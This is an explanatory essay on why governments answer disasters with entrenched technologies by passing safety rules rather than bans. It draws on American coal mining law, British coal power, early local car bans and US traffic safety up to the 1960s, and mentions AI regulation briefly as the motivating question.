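# Why disasters involving entrenched technologies yield safety rules rather than bans

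## What counts as an entrenched technology, a safety rule and a ban

Most technologies that modern economies rely on have caused disasters, such as mine explosions and aircraft crashes. After each bad accident, a government has to decide whether to tighten the rules under which firms build and run the technology or to stop its use, partly or completely, temporarily or permanently. Where an economy relies heavily on the technology, governments have mostly chosen tighter rules. Sometimes they have stopped its use instead, and the disasters alone do not clearly explain why.

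In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, but pesticide production continued worldwide. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and Italy held a referendum the next year and then closed its reactors. Death tolls do not explain the difference. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage dangerous inventions, gives roughly 35 deaths soon after the Chernobyl accident and about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer, a total not clearly larger than Bhopal's.

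France and Britain kept their reactors after Chernobyl, while Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power. *Same events, different trajectories*, by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, compares the four countries and concludes that conditions inside each country before the event did much to shape what came after it. The study covers only one technology, so its finding may not carry over to coal or cars, but it suggests looking at the years before a disaster as well as at the disaster.

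The question matters now because firms and public services are coming to rely on artificial intelligence, and people who expect a serious AI accident disagree about whether governments would respond with rules or a halt. But in everyday use, "ban" can mean anything from a product recall to abolition, so the terms need defining first.

### Rules, halts and bans

The possible responses form a rough scale, from the mildest to the most severe.

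- A **safety rule** is a binding requirement on how people build, operate, inspect or report on a technology, and it lets use continue. Example: the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska and left tankers sailing.
- A **partial halt** stops one model, plant, substance or activity while the rest of the technology continues. Example: the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, when other airliners kept flying.
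- A **moratorium** is a halt that the government means to be temporary, lasting until a date or until someone meets a condition. Example: the US suspension of deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.
- A **ban** is a legal end to making or using a technology, with no set date of return. Example: Germany's nuclear law, under which the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

The scale mixes how much activity stops with how long it stops. The Gulf suspension was temporary, like a moratorium, but it was also a partial halt, because wells already in production kept pumping. A partial halt can also be permanent, as when a government outlaws one chemical and leaves the rest of the industry alone. It is therefore safer to record scope and duration separately for each case.

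A measure's legal form can also differ from its practical effect. A safety rule may cost so much to meet that nobody builds the technology again, while a ban may let its use continue through a twenty-year phase-out. The labels above follow legal form, so any difference in practical effect needs stating too.

### Momentum and the dilemma of control

An entrenched technology is one that many people, firms and public services rely on and could replace only slowly or at great cost.

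The American historian Thomas Hughes developed the concept of technological momentum from the history of electric power. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counts utility management, university departments of electrical engineering, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as parts of a power system, along with generators and wires. Technological momentum means that as such a system grows, its parts come to depend on one another and its direction becomes hard to change. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, contestation, and decline*, quote his description of a mass of machines, firms, agencies, professional societies and schools with "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity".

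The mass in this physical metaphor comes from the groups that depend on the technology. Investors recover their money only if the plant keeps running. Engineers have spent years learning skills that are worth less elsewhere. Universities teach the subject, regulators employ inspectors for it, and customers arrange their habits around the supply. After an accident, each of these groups has a reason to prefer repair to abandonment, so they can push the same way without conspiring.

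A technology's momentum can be broken. Hughes thought this took something on the scale of a war, while the historian Richard Hirsh, whom Sovacool and colleagues also cite, found that social and regulatory movements could do it with the help of technical change. Sovacool and colleagues extend Hughes's scheme with a phase of decline, which they attribute to substitution and transformation. Their examples are French railways, American electric streetcars and British coal.

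Law can also shape a system deeply while it is young. Hughes writes that early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system, while Chicago had a single consolidated one. Acts of Parliament, not British engineers, caused this by keeping electricity supply within the boundaries of the old local governments from 1882 onward. Cases like this persuaded Hughes that people can tame technology, as he told an interviewer in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*.

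The standard explanation for why governments don't control a technology early, when it is easy, comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's own example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but it had no means of foreseeing air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*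 puts more weight on politics, because by the time the risks are clear, groups with an interest in the technology's survival have formed and obstruct control.

Taken literally, the dilemma would make all control impossible, which is too strong a conclusion. Croy objects that knowledge and control are matters of degree, and that with most technologies people are neither wholly ignorant of the effects nor wholly unable to change the technology. A planner in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Collingridge himself did not treat the dilemma as final and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

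*Social Control of Technological Risks* uses the record of the past forty years to argue against the strong reading of entrenchment. Civil aviation became extremely safe long after it became indispensable. The number of sites and operators was manageable, the operators were competent, and engineers could build in several layers of protection to keep one failure from becoming a catastrophe. Regulation of cars came late, when millions of polluting vehicles were already on the road, but it then caught up.

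In each of these successes, governments altered a technology rather than removing it. Cars, for example, became cleaner but stayed on the road. The dilemma may therefore hold much more strongly for bans than for safety rules, because groups with a stake in a mature technology can live with a new valve or an extra inspection but will fight a proposal to close them down.

Entrenchment here means how much people rely on a technology, which is different from how rigid the technology is. Nuclear power has all the features that, according to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge took as signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Collingridge used it as a case study. Yet Italy and Germany gave it up. A reactor is very hard to redesign once it is built, but a country can do without it if the electricity can come from somewhere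 else.

### What a disaster changes

Political scientists call a disaster of this kind a focusing event, meaning one that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the phrase in 1984, and Thomas Birkland, of North Carolina State University, made it precise enough to measure. His book *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

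Kingdon's theory explains why attention is not enough to produce a law. He described three mostly separate streams: problems, ready-made policies, and politics (which party governs, what interest groups want, the national mood). A law becomes possible when the three meet. A disaster supplies only the problem, so somebody must already have a solution and the politics must be favourable. The Exxon Valdez spill fits this pattern. It overcame a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act followed, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*. School shootings in the United States also attract attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

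A disaster can also bring new people into decisions that a small group usually controls. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who has a say in it. An industry and its regulator often have such an arrangement, and a crash or an explosion brings in legislators and reporters who normally ignore the subject.

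Birkland (2019) writes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but may also change nothing. Those who want change have to attach their proposal to the event quickly, because delay shifts the debate from alarm to the cost of acting, which helps opponents. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event often fails to open a window for policy change, and that experience accumulated over several events does more. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned anything, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

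If Kingdon is right, a disaster should favour safety rules over bans even without entrenchment. Inspectors and engineers usually have many proposals ready that their employers or legislators turned down earlier, while workable plans for doing without the technology are rarer. This is an inference from Kingdon's theory, not a finding of Birkland's, and Italy shows that a strong enough movement can also have a closure plan ready.

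### Four yardsticks, read before the disaster

Birkland admits that his theory works only in retrospect, because the force of an event can be judged only by what follows. Entrenchment raises the same problem in a worse form. If we call coal entrenched because it survived its disasters, then "entrenched technologies survive disasters" is true by definition and explains nothing. To avoid this, we can judge how entrenched a technology was by four facts that someone could have looked up the year before the accident.

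The *share of a vital supply* is the fraction of a country's electricity, fuel, food or transport that comes from the technology. It must be a national figure because national governments make most of these decisions, and the same technology can provide most of the supply in one country and very little in another. Research on nuclear power offers some support for this measure. Dei and colleagues cite earlier work in which countries that depended heavily on nuclear power tended to have less public opposition to it, because citizens feared the economic cost of giving it up.

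*Jobs and capital* are the mass in Hughes's metaphor: the people the industry employs, the suppliers who depend on it, and the plant that owners have not yet paid for. Their location matters as well as their number. If ten thousand jobs are concentrated in a few mining districts, the representatives of those districts will vote mainly to protect them, but if the same number are scattered over a country, no representative may do so.

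A *substitute* is another way of getting what the technology provides, available at the time of the disaster. A power station, for example, counts only if it is already built and has spare capacity. The availability of substitutes also helps to explain partial halts. When a regulator grounds one type of aircraft, other types can replace it, which keeps the disruption to a level that airlines and passengers will accept. Grounding all aircraft would leave most long journeys with no substitute.

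The *number of users who would lose something* differs from the supply share when users cannot tell one source from another. Someone who switches on a lamp does not notice which power station feeds it, so a country might replace a large share of its electricity supply while few households feel any loss apart from any increase in their bills. By contrast, a ban on cars would take something from every driver.

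A disaster involving a technology with a large share, many jobs, many users and poor substitutes should lead to new safety rules, or at most a partial halt or a short moratorium. Bans should fall on technologies with small shares and good substitutes. A ban on a highly entrenched technology would count against this idea, as would several marginal technologies surviving terrible accidents without new restrictions. These measures omit factors that Dei and colleagues found in the research on nuclear power, including centralised government, ties to a weapons programme and the strength of protest movements. Such factors probably explain any case where two countries score alike but act differently.

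Six questions make the cases comparable: what happened, what people proposed, what the government halted, which rules followed, whether the rules worked, and whether they lasted. The question about proposals matters because, if nobody with any power asked for a ban, its absence is weak evidence of how well the technology could have resisted one. Judging whether the rules worked requires figures on deaths or accidents from before and after, compared with the existing trend, since many industries were already growing safer. Judging whether the rules lasted requires following them for longer than the two years in which Birkland looked for an event's effect on the agenda, because an industry can keep asking for exemptions long after that.

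## Coal mine explosions and American mining law

Few technologies have been as entrenched as coal was in the United States in 1907. Coal supplied about three quarters of the country's energy (10.0 of 13.2 quadrillion British thermal units in 1905 and 12.7 of 16.6 in 1910), according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. In 1907, coal mines employed 680,492 people and killed 3,242 of them, or one in every 210, according to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*.

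By 1969 the workforce had shrunk to 133,302. According to the EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, coal's share of energy had dropped to less than a fifth, and both oil and natural gas had overtaken it. But coal still generated nearly half of the country's electricity. Between those two dates Congress passed a series of mining laws, each after men had died in explosions, and none of them stopped the industry.

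### A bureau that could not inspect

On December 6, 1907, an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed about 362 men and boys. Thirteen days later another killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania.

Before that month the national press had paid little attention to deaths in coal mines, mainly because most miners died one at a time. In *Coalmining Safety in the Progressive Period*, William Graebner (1976) reports 1,504 underground deaths in soft-coal mines in 1906, only 219 of them from explosions. About half of all deaths came from falls of roof and coal that killed one or two miners at a time. Monongah changed this partly because the disaster was so large and partly because many people had thought its mines were well equipped. The miners' union disputed that, but if a good mine could blow up, state inspection seemed inadequate. A West Virginia legislative committee concluded that lawmakers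 could do little until scientists understood what made coal dust explode.

The first federal response was research. In 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines to study and reduce mine accidents, but its staff had no authority to inspect mines until 1941, according to MSHA's *History of Mine Safety and Health Legislation*.

Mine owners wanted federal involvement for competitive reasons. Coal from different states was sold in the same markets, so a state that required better ventilation raised its own operators' costs and helped their rivals in other states. George Schluederberg, a Pittsburgh operator, supported uniform laws before a federal commission in 1900 because they would let all operators compete on equal terms. John Mitchell, president of the United Mine Workers, also wanted uniform laws, but to raise standards in the states with the weakest ones. Graebner concludes that operators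 influenced the bureau's creation more than any other group, and considers it a business reform.

J. Davitt McAteer, who later ran MSHA, writes in The West Virginia Encyclopedia that some people thought federal regulation was meant to fend off state laws that might hurt local competitiveness. West Virginia's legislature rejected every mine safety bill in 1908, the year after the Monongah explosion.

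In *The Irony of Reform*, the economist Price Fishback (2006) studied how large employers dealt with state safety laws between 1869 and 1930. He found that those in coal acted defensively, keeping the laws narrow, pressing for rules that inspectors would enforce more against workers than against managers, and weakening enforcement. These operators had little to fear from a federal bureau that could only do research, which may be why so many supported it.

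### Centralia, West Frankfort and the act of 1952

The 1941 law let federal inspectors into the mines but gave them no power to enforce their recommendations, according to Forbes (1954) in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*. In March 1947 an explosion at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 men.

The government then happened to have more power over the mines than the inspection law gave it, because it had seized the soft-coal mines during a strike in 1946 and was still formally running them. John L. Lewis, the union's president, called 400,000 members out for six days of mourning, and the interior secretary, Julius Krug, ordered 518 mines to stay closed afterwards for federal inspection, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015). Lewis asked Congress why Krug had not found those mines unsafe before the men died. In testimony reprinted in Past Daily's *John L. Lewis*,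 he also said that the Bureau of Mines' director knew of only two mines that complied with the safety code. If so, strict enforcement would have shut almost the whole industry. Krug's closures were temporary, and the country still mined close to a record tonnage that year.

Congress gave inspectors permanent power to close mines only after the next large disaster, which killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois, in December 1951. The act of July 1952 introduced annual inspections at some underground mines and let inspectors order miners out when danger was imminent. President Truman signed it but listed its faults in a statement (Truman Library, 1952). The act exempted mines with fewer than 15 people underground. Its rules covered only the causes of major disasters, which accounted for about 7% of coal-mining deaths over the previous twenty years. Other exemptions, meant to save the industry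 money, let operators keep dangerous electrical equipment and faulty ventilation for years.

The 1952 act therefore covered the kind of accident that had made the newspapers and left the states to regulate the accidents that caused most deaths. Attention to a disaster can bring about a law and also narrow its scope.

### Farmington and the act of 1969

On November 20, 1968, an explosion and fire killed 78 men at Farmington, West Virginia, a few miles from Monongah. The Johnson administration had already proposed a bill with much stronger enforcement that autumn, too late for Congress to act, and the Nixon administration expanded it after Farmington, according to MSHA's *Mining Disasters*. This matches John Kingdon's account of how laws pass, since the explosion drew attention to a solution that officials had already written.

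Miners supplied much of the political pressure. In early 1969, against the wishes of their union's leaders, 40,000 West Virginia miners went on strike for health and safety laws. Three doctors toured the coalfields to talk about black lung, the disabling disease caused by breathing coal dust. The strike won a state law on compensation for the disease. Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman, paid for Farmington widows and hundreds of miners to come to Washington, and people had already seen the disaster on television. This account comes from Hechler's own article in The West Virginia Encyclopedia, *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*, so it may give his side too much credit. But the federal bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 389 to 4, as Lawyers, Guns & Money reports.

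The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which Nixon signed on December 30, 1969, went well beyond explosions:

- Inspectors had to visit every underground coal mine four times a year and every surface mine twice.
- Every violation carried a mandatory fine, and knowing and wilful violations became crimes.
- Operators had to keep breathable coal dust below a legal limit, at first 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air and later 2.
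- Miners whom black lung had totally disabled received federal benefits.
- Inspectors could close a mine, or part of one, when they found an imminent danger.

The act also ended the exemptions for mines that the law had classed as free of gas, and gave miners the right to request an inspection.

No influential figure proposed to stop mining coal, either in 1969 or after the earlier disasters. The most radical demand was to close unsafe mines until they were safe. Lewis, the industry's fiercest critic, argued that the country owed miners protection because everybody else lived in comfort on their coal. His union's members needed the mines open as much as the owners did. The closest thing to a proposed ban was Hechler's 1971 bill to abolish strip mining, which was meant to protect the land rather than miners. In 1977 Congress regulated strip mining instead.

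The history of coal is therefore better evidence of how heavy dependence keeps people from considering a ban than of how the industry would have withstood one.

### How a closure order works

Under the 1969 act, inspectors look for any condition, such as methane building up at the coal face, that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. An inspector who finds one decides how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area except those needed to make it safe. The order stands until an inspector finds that the danger has passed.

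This is a partial halt, which closes one section or one mine until the operator meets a condition. Other mines keep producing, so customers can usually buy their coal elsewhere and are inconvenienced at worst. The owner of the closed mine bears most of the cost, along with its miners if they lose pay. Closing all coal mines at once would have left power stations and steelworks short of fuel within weeks or months.

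Operators fought this power harder than they fought inspections. Truman thought the 1952 act's procedures for postponing orders might make enforcement impossible, and in 1969 operators told Congress that stricter regulation would make the industry uncompetitive. *Safety regulation and firm size*, a study of the 1969 act, found that the act forced some small mines to close, so for those mines the safety rules had the effect of a ban.

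### Sago, Upper Big Branch and the limits of the pattern

In 1976 a disaster in Letcher County, Kentucky, killed 26 people, and the next year Congress passed the law that still governs safety in American mines. It put coal and other mines under one statute and strengthened protection for miners who reported hazards. It also moved enforcement from the Interior Department to the Labor Department. The inspectors had originally worked for Interior's Bureau of Mines, and officials wanted to end the apparent conflict of interest, since Interior was also responsible for developing mineral resources.

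In January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia trapped 13 men, and only one survived. Within six months Congress passed a new act that emphasized emergency response and underground communications. International Coal News reported that the union, the National Mining Association and the West Virginia Coal Association supported it. Operators could accept a federal law that mostly added rescue equipment.

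The sequence of disaster followed by legislation broke in 2010, after an April explosion at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia killed 29 miners in the worst American coal disaster in forty years. The bill that followed would have raised penalties, protected whistleblowers and made it easier to close mines with a record of problems. In December the House voted for it by 214 to 193, but it failed because House leaders had brought it up under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. HuffPost (2010) reported that 27 Democrats and all but one of the Republicans voted against it, and quoted a bitter response to the defeat: "Every mine law ever wrote has been written in blood". The Senate was unlikely to pass the bill before a new Congress arrived, and Siobhan Hughes (2010), in *House Fails to Pass Mine-Safety Bill*, took the vote as a sign of the coal industry's strength.

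Congress passed a mine safety law in 1969 but failed to pass one in 2010. Dependence on coal does not explain the difference, since the industry employed 133,302 workers in 1969 and 135,500 in 2010 and supplied about a fifth of the country's energy in both years. In 1969, miners held a mass strike, federal law was plainly weak, and both parties voted for the bill. By 2010 a strict law already existed, and the debate was over how easily inspectors could use their power to close mines. The industry and most Republicans would not give way on that.

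### Deaths before and after each law

The rates below are MSHA's count of deaths divided by its count of miners. Each row compares the five years before a law, or the failure to pass one, with the five years after.

| Event | Deaths per 100,000 miners, before | Deaths per 100,000 miners, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Mines, 1910 | 384 (1905–09) | 340 (1911–15) | −11% |
| Inspection law, 1941 | 227 (1936–40) | 264 (1942–46) | +16% |
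| Act of 1952 | 173 (1947–51) | 156 (1953–57) | −10% |
| Act of 1969 | 175 (1965–69) | 110 (1970–74) | −37% |
| Act of 1977 | 69 (1973–77) | 52 (1978–82) | −24% |
| Act of 2006 | 27 (2001–05) | 22 (2007–11) | −18% |
| No act after Upper Big Branch, 2010 | 24 (2005–09) | 14 (2011–15) | −41% |

These rates are crude. They count people instead of hours, so the longer shifts of the Second World War probably inflate the figure after 1941, and from 1973 they include office workers, who rarely die in mining accidents. Even so, the three laws before 1969 had no clear effect. In 1957, five years after the 1952 act, the death rate was 188, higher than in the year of the West Frankfort explosion.

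The fall after 1969 is much larger, and a shrinking workforce cannot account for it, because employment nearly doubled between 1969 and 1979 while annual deaths fell from 203 to 144. *Fatality rates and regulatory policies in bituminous coal mining, United States, 1959-1981* reports that the rate for underground miners had barely changed in the eleven years before the act, while the rate for surface miners was rising, so the fall did not continue an existing trend. Both rates fell once the law was in force, so a shift towards surface mining, which is safer, was not the whole cause. Both rose again from 1979, which the article treats as a warning against relaxing the rules.

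The effects of technology are harder to separate from those of the law. NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace health, considers the legislation important but also credits roof bolts, better ventilation, dust suppression and materials that do not burn, some of which the law required. Regression studies try to hold other influences constant. *Evaluating the impacts of the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* concluded that the 1969 act had lowered fatal injury rates and had probably lowered non-fatal ones, though less consistently from state to state. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) attributed the improvement to the stronger inspectorate and found that fines had made almost no difference. *Safety regulation and firm size*, however, found lower productivity and a rise in non-fatal accidents after 1970, so counting deaths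 alone may overstate the benefit.

Later rules seem to have done less, perhaps because the largest gains had already come. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) found no measurable effect of the 2006 act on severe accidents, and cited earlier work that found very small effects from MSHA's enforcement.

Their own study tracked American coal mines from 2000 to 2014 to see how a disaster affects other mines nearby, leaving out the mines where the disasters happened. In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had 17% fewer less-severe accidents per hour worked and 83% fewer deaths. Productivity fell by 11%, and the mines had more managers. Inspectors had not stepped up their visits to these mines, so the likelier causes are fear of blame and a changed view of the risk. Deaths at any one group of mines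 are rare enough that the 83% could easily be too high or too low. But the result helps to explain how the death rate could fall by two fifths after Upper Big Branch without a new act. Some of the improvement after earlier disasters may also have come from owners' fear rather than from new laws.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Eight of the 62,246 US coal miners died in accidents in 2025, a rate of about 13 per 100,000. Coal now supplies about 9% of American energy, and federal inspectors still visit the mines. Across all mines, MSHA issued 87,372 citations and orders in fiscal 2025, down from 94,352 a year earlier and 99,541 in 2019. Inspection hours per mine fell from 42 to 41 over the last year. Deaths in all US mining rose from 28 in 2024 to 33 in 2025, according to North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026), although the injury rate fell to a ten-year low.

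By contrast, lung disease is getting worse. NIOSH reported in August 2026 that 32% of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia had black lung, the highest rate since 1978. As the thick seams run out, miners cut through more sandstone, whose silica dust is especially harmful. MSHA adopted a stricter silica limit in 2024, but *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by advocates for miners, says the Trump administration has not enforced it. The report adds that the government had projected the limit would cost the coal industry only $8.2 million a year, and it describes mass layoffs at NIOSH and understaffing at MSHA. Myers (2026), in *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*, reports that the administration proposed revising the rule in November 2026 and that miners' advocates called the proposal a handout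 to coal companies. That month MSHA also issued five final rules removing requirements it considers obsolete.

Like roof falls in 1906, black lung kills miners one at a time, and it does so slowly, so no single day's deaths force Congress to act. In 1969, doctors and striking miners got dust rules into a law that an explosion had prompted. The rules against explosions have lasted better than the rules on dust, which makes miners ill years after they breathe it.

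### The end of coal power in Britain

Britain has stopped burning coal for electricity altogether. Its last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on September 30, 2024.

Britain's partial halt to coal burning followed deaths from smoke, not a mining disaster. In 1913 an explosion at Senghenydd in Wales killed 439 men, more than died at Monongah, and Britain went on mining. In December 1952 coal smoke trapped over London killed thousands of people. Parliament responded with the Clean Air Act of 1956, which let councils restrict smoky fuels in chosen areas, while power stations went on burning coal.

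Britain decided to end coal power much later, and on climate grounds. In 2012 coal generated about two fifths of the country's electricity. Gas-fired stations could replace much of it, wind power was growing quickly, and from 2013 a carbon tax made coal less attractive to burn. In 2015 the government announced that coal power would end by 2025, and it later brought the date forward to October 2024. By 2023 coal's share had fallen to about 1%, so very little generation had to be replaced when Ratcliffe closed the following year.

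## Cars, from early local bans to the safety law of 1966

American coal mining never faced a ban, but a few local governments banned cars in the early twentieth century, when hardly anyone owned one and they did far less harm than they later would. By 1966 cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, and Congress responded by regulating how manufacturers built them rather than banning them.

### Graubünden and Prince Edward Island

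In August 1900 the government of Graubünden, a large, thinly populated canton in the Swiss Alps, banned cars from all its roads. It acted on complaints about speed, noise and smell, according to Landwehr's *Graubünden* (2024). When the canton's parliament tried to open some roads in 1906, opponents forced a referendum, and voters upheld the total ban.

They kept upholding it for most of the next two decades. Landwehr counts nine cantonal votes, Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* counts ten, and Zwischengas, a classic-car magazine, mentions seven initiatives in *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils*, an article on a museum exhibition. In June 1923 the voters opened some roads for a trial period, according to an official notice in Zwischengas' archive, but the trial ran out at the end of 1924 and the full ban returned.

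The ban's supporters had practical reasons. Carriage drivers feared that their horses would bolt on narrow mountain roads. Farmers saw no reason to pay for roads so that rich visitors could drive past and cover them in dust, and local hauliers feared for their trade. The canton had also invested heavily in the Rhaetian Railway, which did not want competition. In an interview for *Graubünden’s hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025), the historian Simon Bundi adds that few taxpayers had to maintain a very long road network.

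At first the ban did the canton little harm. Motorists had to hire horses or oxen to tow their cars from the border, and many resorts thought their guests came for the quiet. Then, during the First World War, the army took horses, and lorries had to bring in food. Doctors wanted cars to reach remote valleys. In 1919 the federal post office, which the cantonal ban did not bind, started a bus service that cut nearly three hours from the journey between Reichenau and Flims. The resorts began to worry about losing customers. On June 21, 1925, 52% of voters chose to lift the ban. The absence of farmers, who were up in the mountains with their cattle, may have helped. The canton had 136 passenger cars at the end of that year and has about 126,000 now, for some 200,000 people.

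Prince Edward Island, a farming province on Canada's Atlantic coast, banned cars in March 1908, when it had about half a dozen. Drivers faced a $500 fine or six months in jail. George McPhee, an opponent of cars, complained in a letter to a newspaper that without a ban "a minority of five will rule a majority of 103,259". The letter survives in a memoir by W. K. Rogers, one of the five, reprinted in PEI History's *How W K Rogers (1868-1937) Earned the Name “Good Roads Rogers”* (2017). Rogers announced in the newspaper that he would drive around Charlottetown on the evening the ban became law, and he did. Nobody arrested him, so he had to find someone to lodge a complaint before he could challenge the law in court, where he lost.

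Rogers later estimated that the ban had cost the island half a million dollars a year in tourism. Businessmen lobbying for repeal in 1913 had put the loss at $90,000. Both figures came from people who wanted the ban lifted, and neither is reliable. The gap between them suggests that Rogers's estimate grew over time.

In 1913 Prince Edward Island's legislature allowed cars on some roads three days a week. In a plebiscite that summer, roughly nine in ten voters wanted the full ban back. The government then opened a road only if 75% of the people living along it asked. *Incidents Recalled As Cars Came Here* (Matheson, 1968) quotes the memoirs of former premier A. E. Arsenault, who wrote that in 1917 young men opposed to cars buried mower blades in the wheel tracks at Covehead and shredded the tires of two cars. Arsenault opened every road in September 1919. He wrote that within a few years,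 nearly every member of a delegation that had demanded closed roads owned a car.

Cars were barely entrenched in either place when the bans began. Horses and railways provided almost all of the transport, and cars employed almost nobody. The bans failed as this changed. Other places kept buying and improving cars, so a canton or a province could delay its own dependence on them but could not influence how useful and cheap they became. Mackinac Island in Michigan banned cars in 1898 and still does, although Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, describes Prince Edward Island as alone in North America in banning them. Mackinac still has a substitute for cars, since it is only a few miles around and visitors get about by bicycle and carriage.

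### Street deaths and the Cincinnati vote

As cars spread quickly through American cities, deaths rose. The historian Peter Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that by 1923 cars were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year, about three quarters of them pedestrians. His article *Street Rivals* (2007) puts the number of deaths in the 1920s at well over 210,000, three or four times that of the decade before.

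Most city people then saw the street as a public space for walking and children's play, and the motorist as an intruder. Judges and juries usually sided with the pedestrian. Many people wanted to hold cars to the speed of the horse-drawn traffic they were replacing. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. Drivers ignored such limits, so some reformers called for governors, devices that physically prevent a car from exceeding a set speed. When the magazine American City surveyed police chiefs in the 1920s, 318 favored governors and 161 opposed them.

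In November 1923, Cincinnati voted on an ordinance that would have required every car in the city to carry a governor that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. More than 42,000 people, over a tenth of the population, had signed petitions for it, but it lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012.

Money explains some of the defeat. Supporters spent $1,392.66, all of it from one manufacturer, while 2,200 people and companies gave $7,365.50 to the opposing campaign, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Opponents also had good arguments. A governor could not slow a car coasting downhill in neutral, and out-of-town motorists would have had to install one or stay away. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the ordinance. A majority that large suggests many voters, including people who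 had signed the petition, did not want to cut Cincinnati off from the car trade.

The governor ordinance was nominally a safety rule, since it would have let cars stay on the road. But car dealers and manufacturers fought it as if it were a ban, because speed was much of what made a car worth buying. An industry can more easily accept a rule that adds a part to its product than one that removes the product's main attraction.

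### How blame moved to pedestrians and drivers

The vote frightened the industry even though it had won. Until then, newspapers had usually blamed motorists for deaths in the street. In Norton's account, car clubs, dealers and manufacturers set out to change that.

Their most useful tool was the word "jaywalker." A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too ignorant to walk properly in a city. Safety campaigns spread the insult. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the middle of a block, and in a New York parade a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Norton searched five large newspapers and found the word in 119 articles in all the years through 1922 and in 124 in 1924 alone.

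The manufacturers' trade association also tried to influence accident statistics. It sent newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, assigned blame and sent the results back as news. George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced before the first forms arrived that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. In 1924 Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York's traffic court, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents, and he suspected the industry was behind it.

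Los Angeles turned the new idea into law in January 1925 with a traffic code that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. A coalition led by car interests had commissioned the code. The police began by blowing whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, because embarrassment worked better than fines. Other cities copied the code.

Norton's evidence that the industry worked to shift the blame is strong, but the effect of its campaign is harder to judge. Los Angeles already had many drivers, and Norton concedes that its newspapers may have shared their readers' sympathies. Pedestrians also had reason to leave the road to avoid being hit, whatever anyone called them.

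For the next forty years, traffic safety mostly meant better roads, driver education and policing. Much of the blame once placed on pedestrians shifted to drivers, and the design of the car got little attention. Carmakers had reason to like this approach because it put the duty to change on their customers.

### Nader, General Motors and the act of 1966

Deaths per mile driven had fallen for most of those forty years, but they rose between 1961 and 1966, when annual road deaths in the United States went from about 36,000 to 51,000. By then the country had about 90 million motor vehicles. A large part of its workforce and most of its suburbs depended on them, and no prominent politician suggested giving them up.

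Crash researchers had argued since the 1940s that much of the harm happens in a second collision, when the occupant's body hits the steering column, dashboard or windshield. If so, a car that held people in place and had softer surfaces could save them even when the driver made a mistake. This argument shifted attention from drivers' character to the engineering of cars. Congress took a first step in 1964 by ordering safety standards for the cars the federal government bought.

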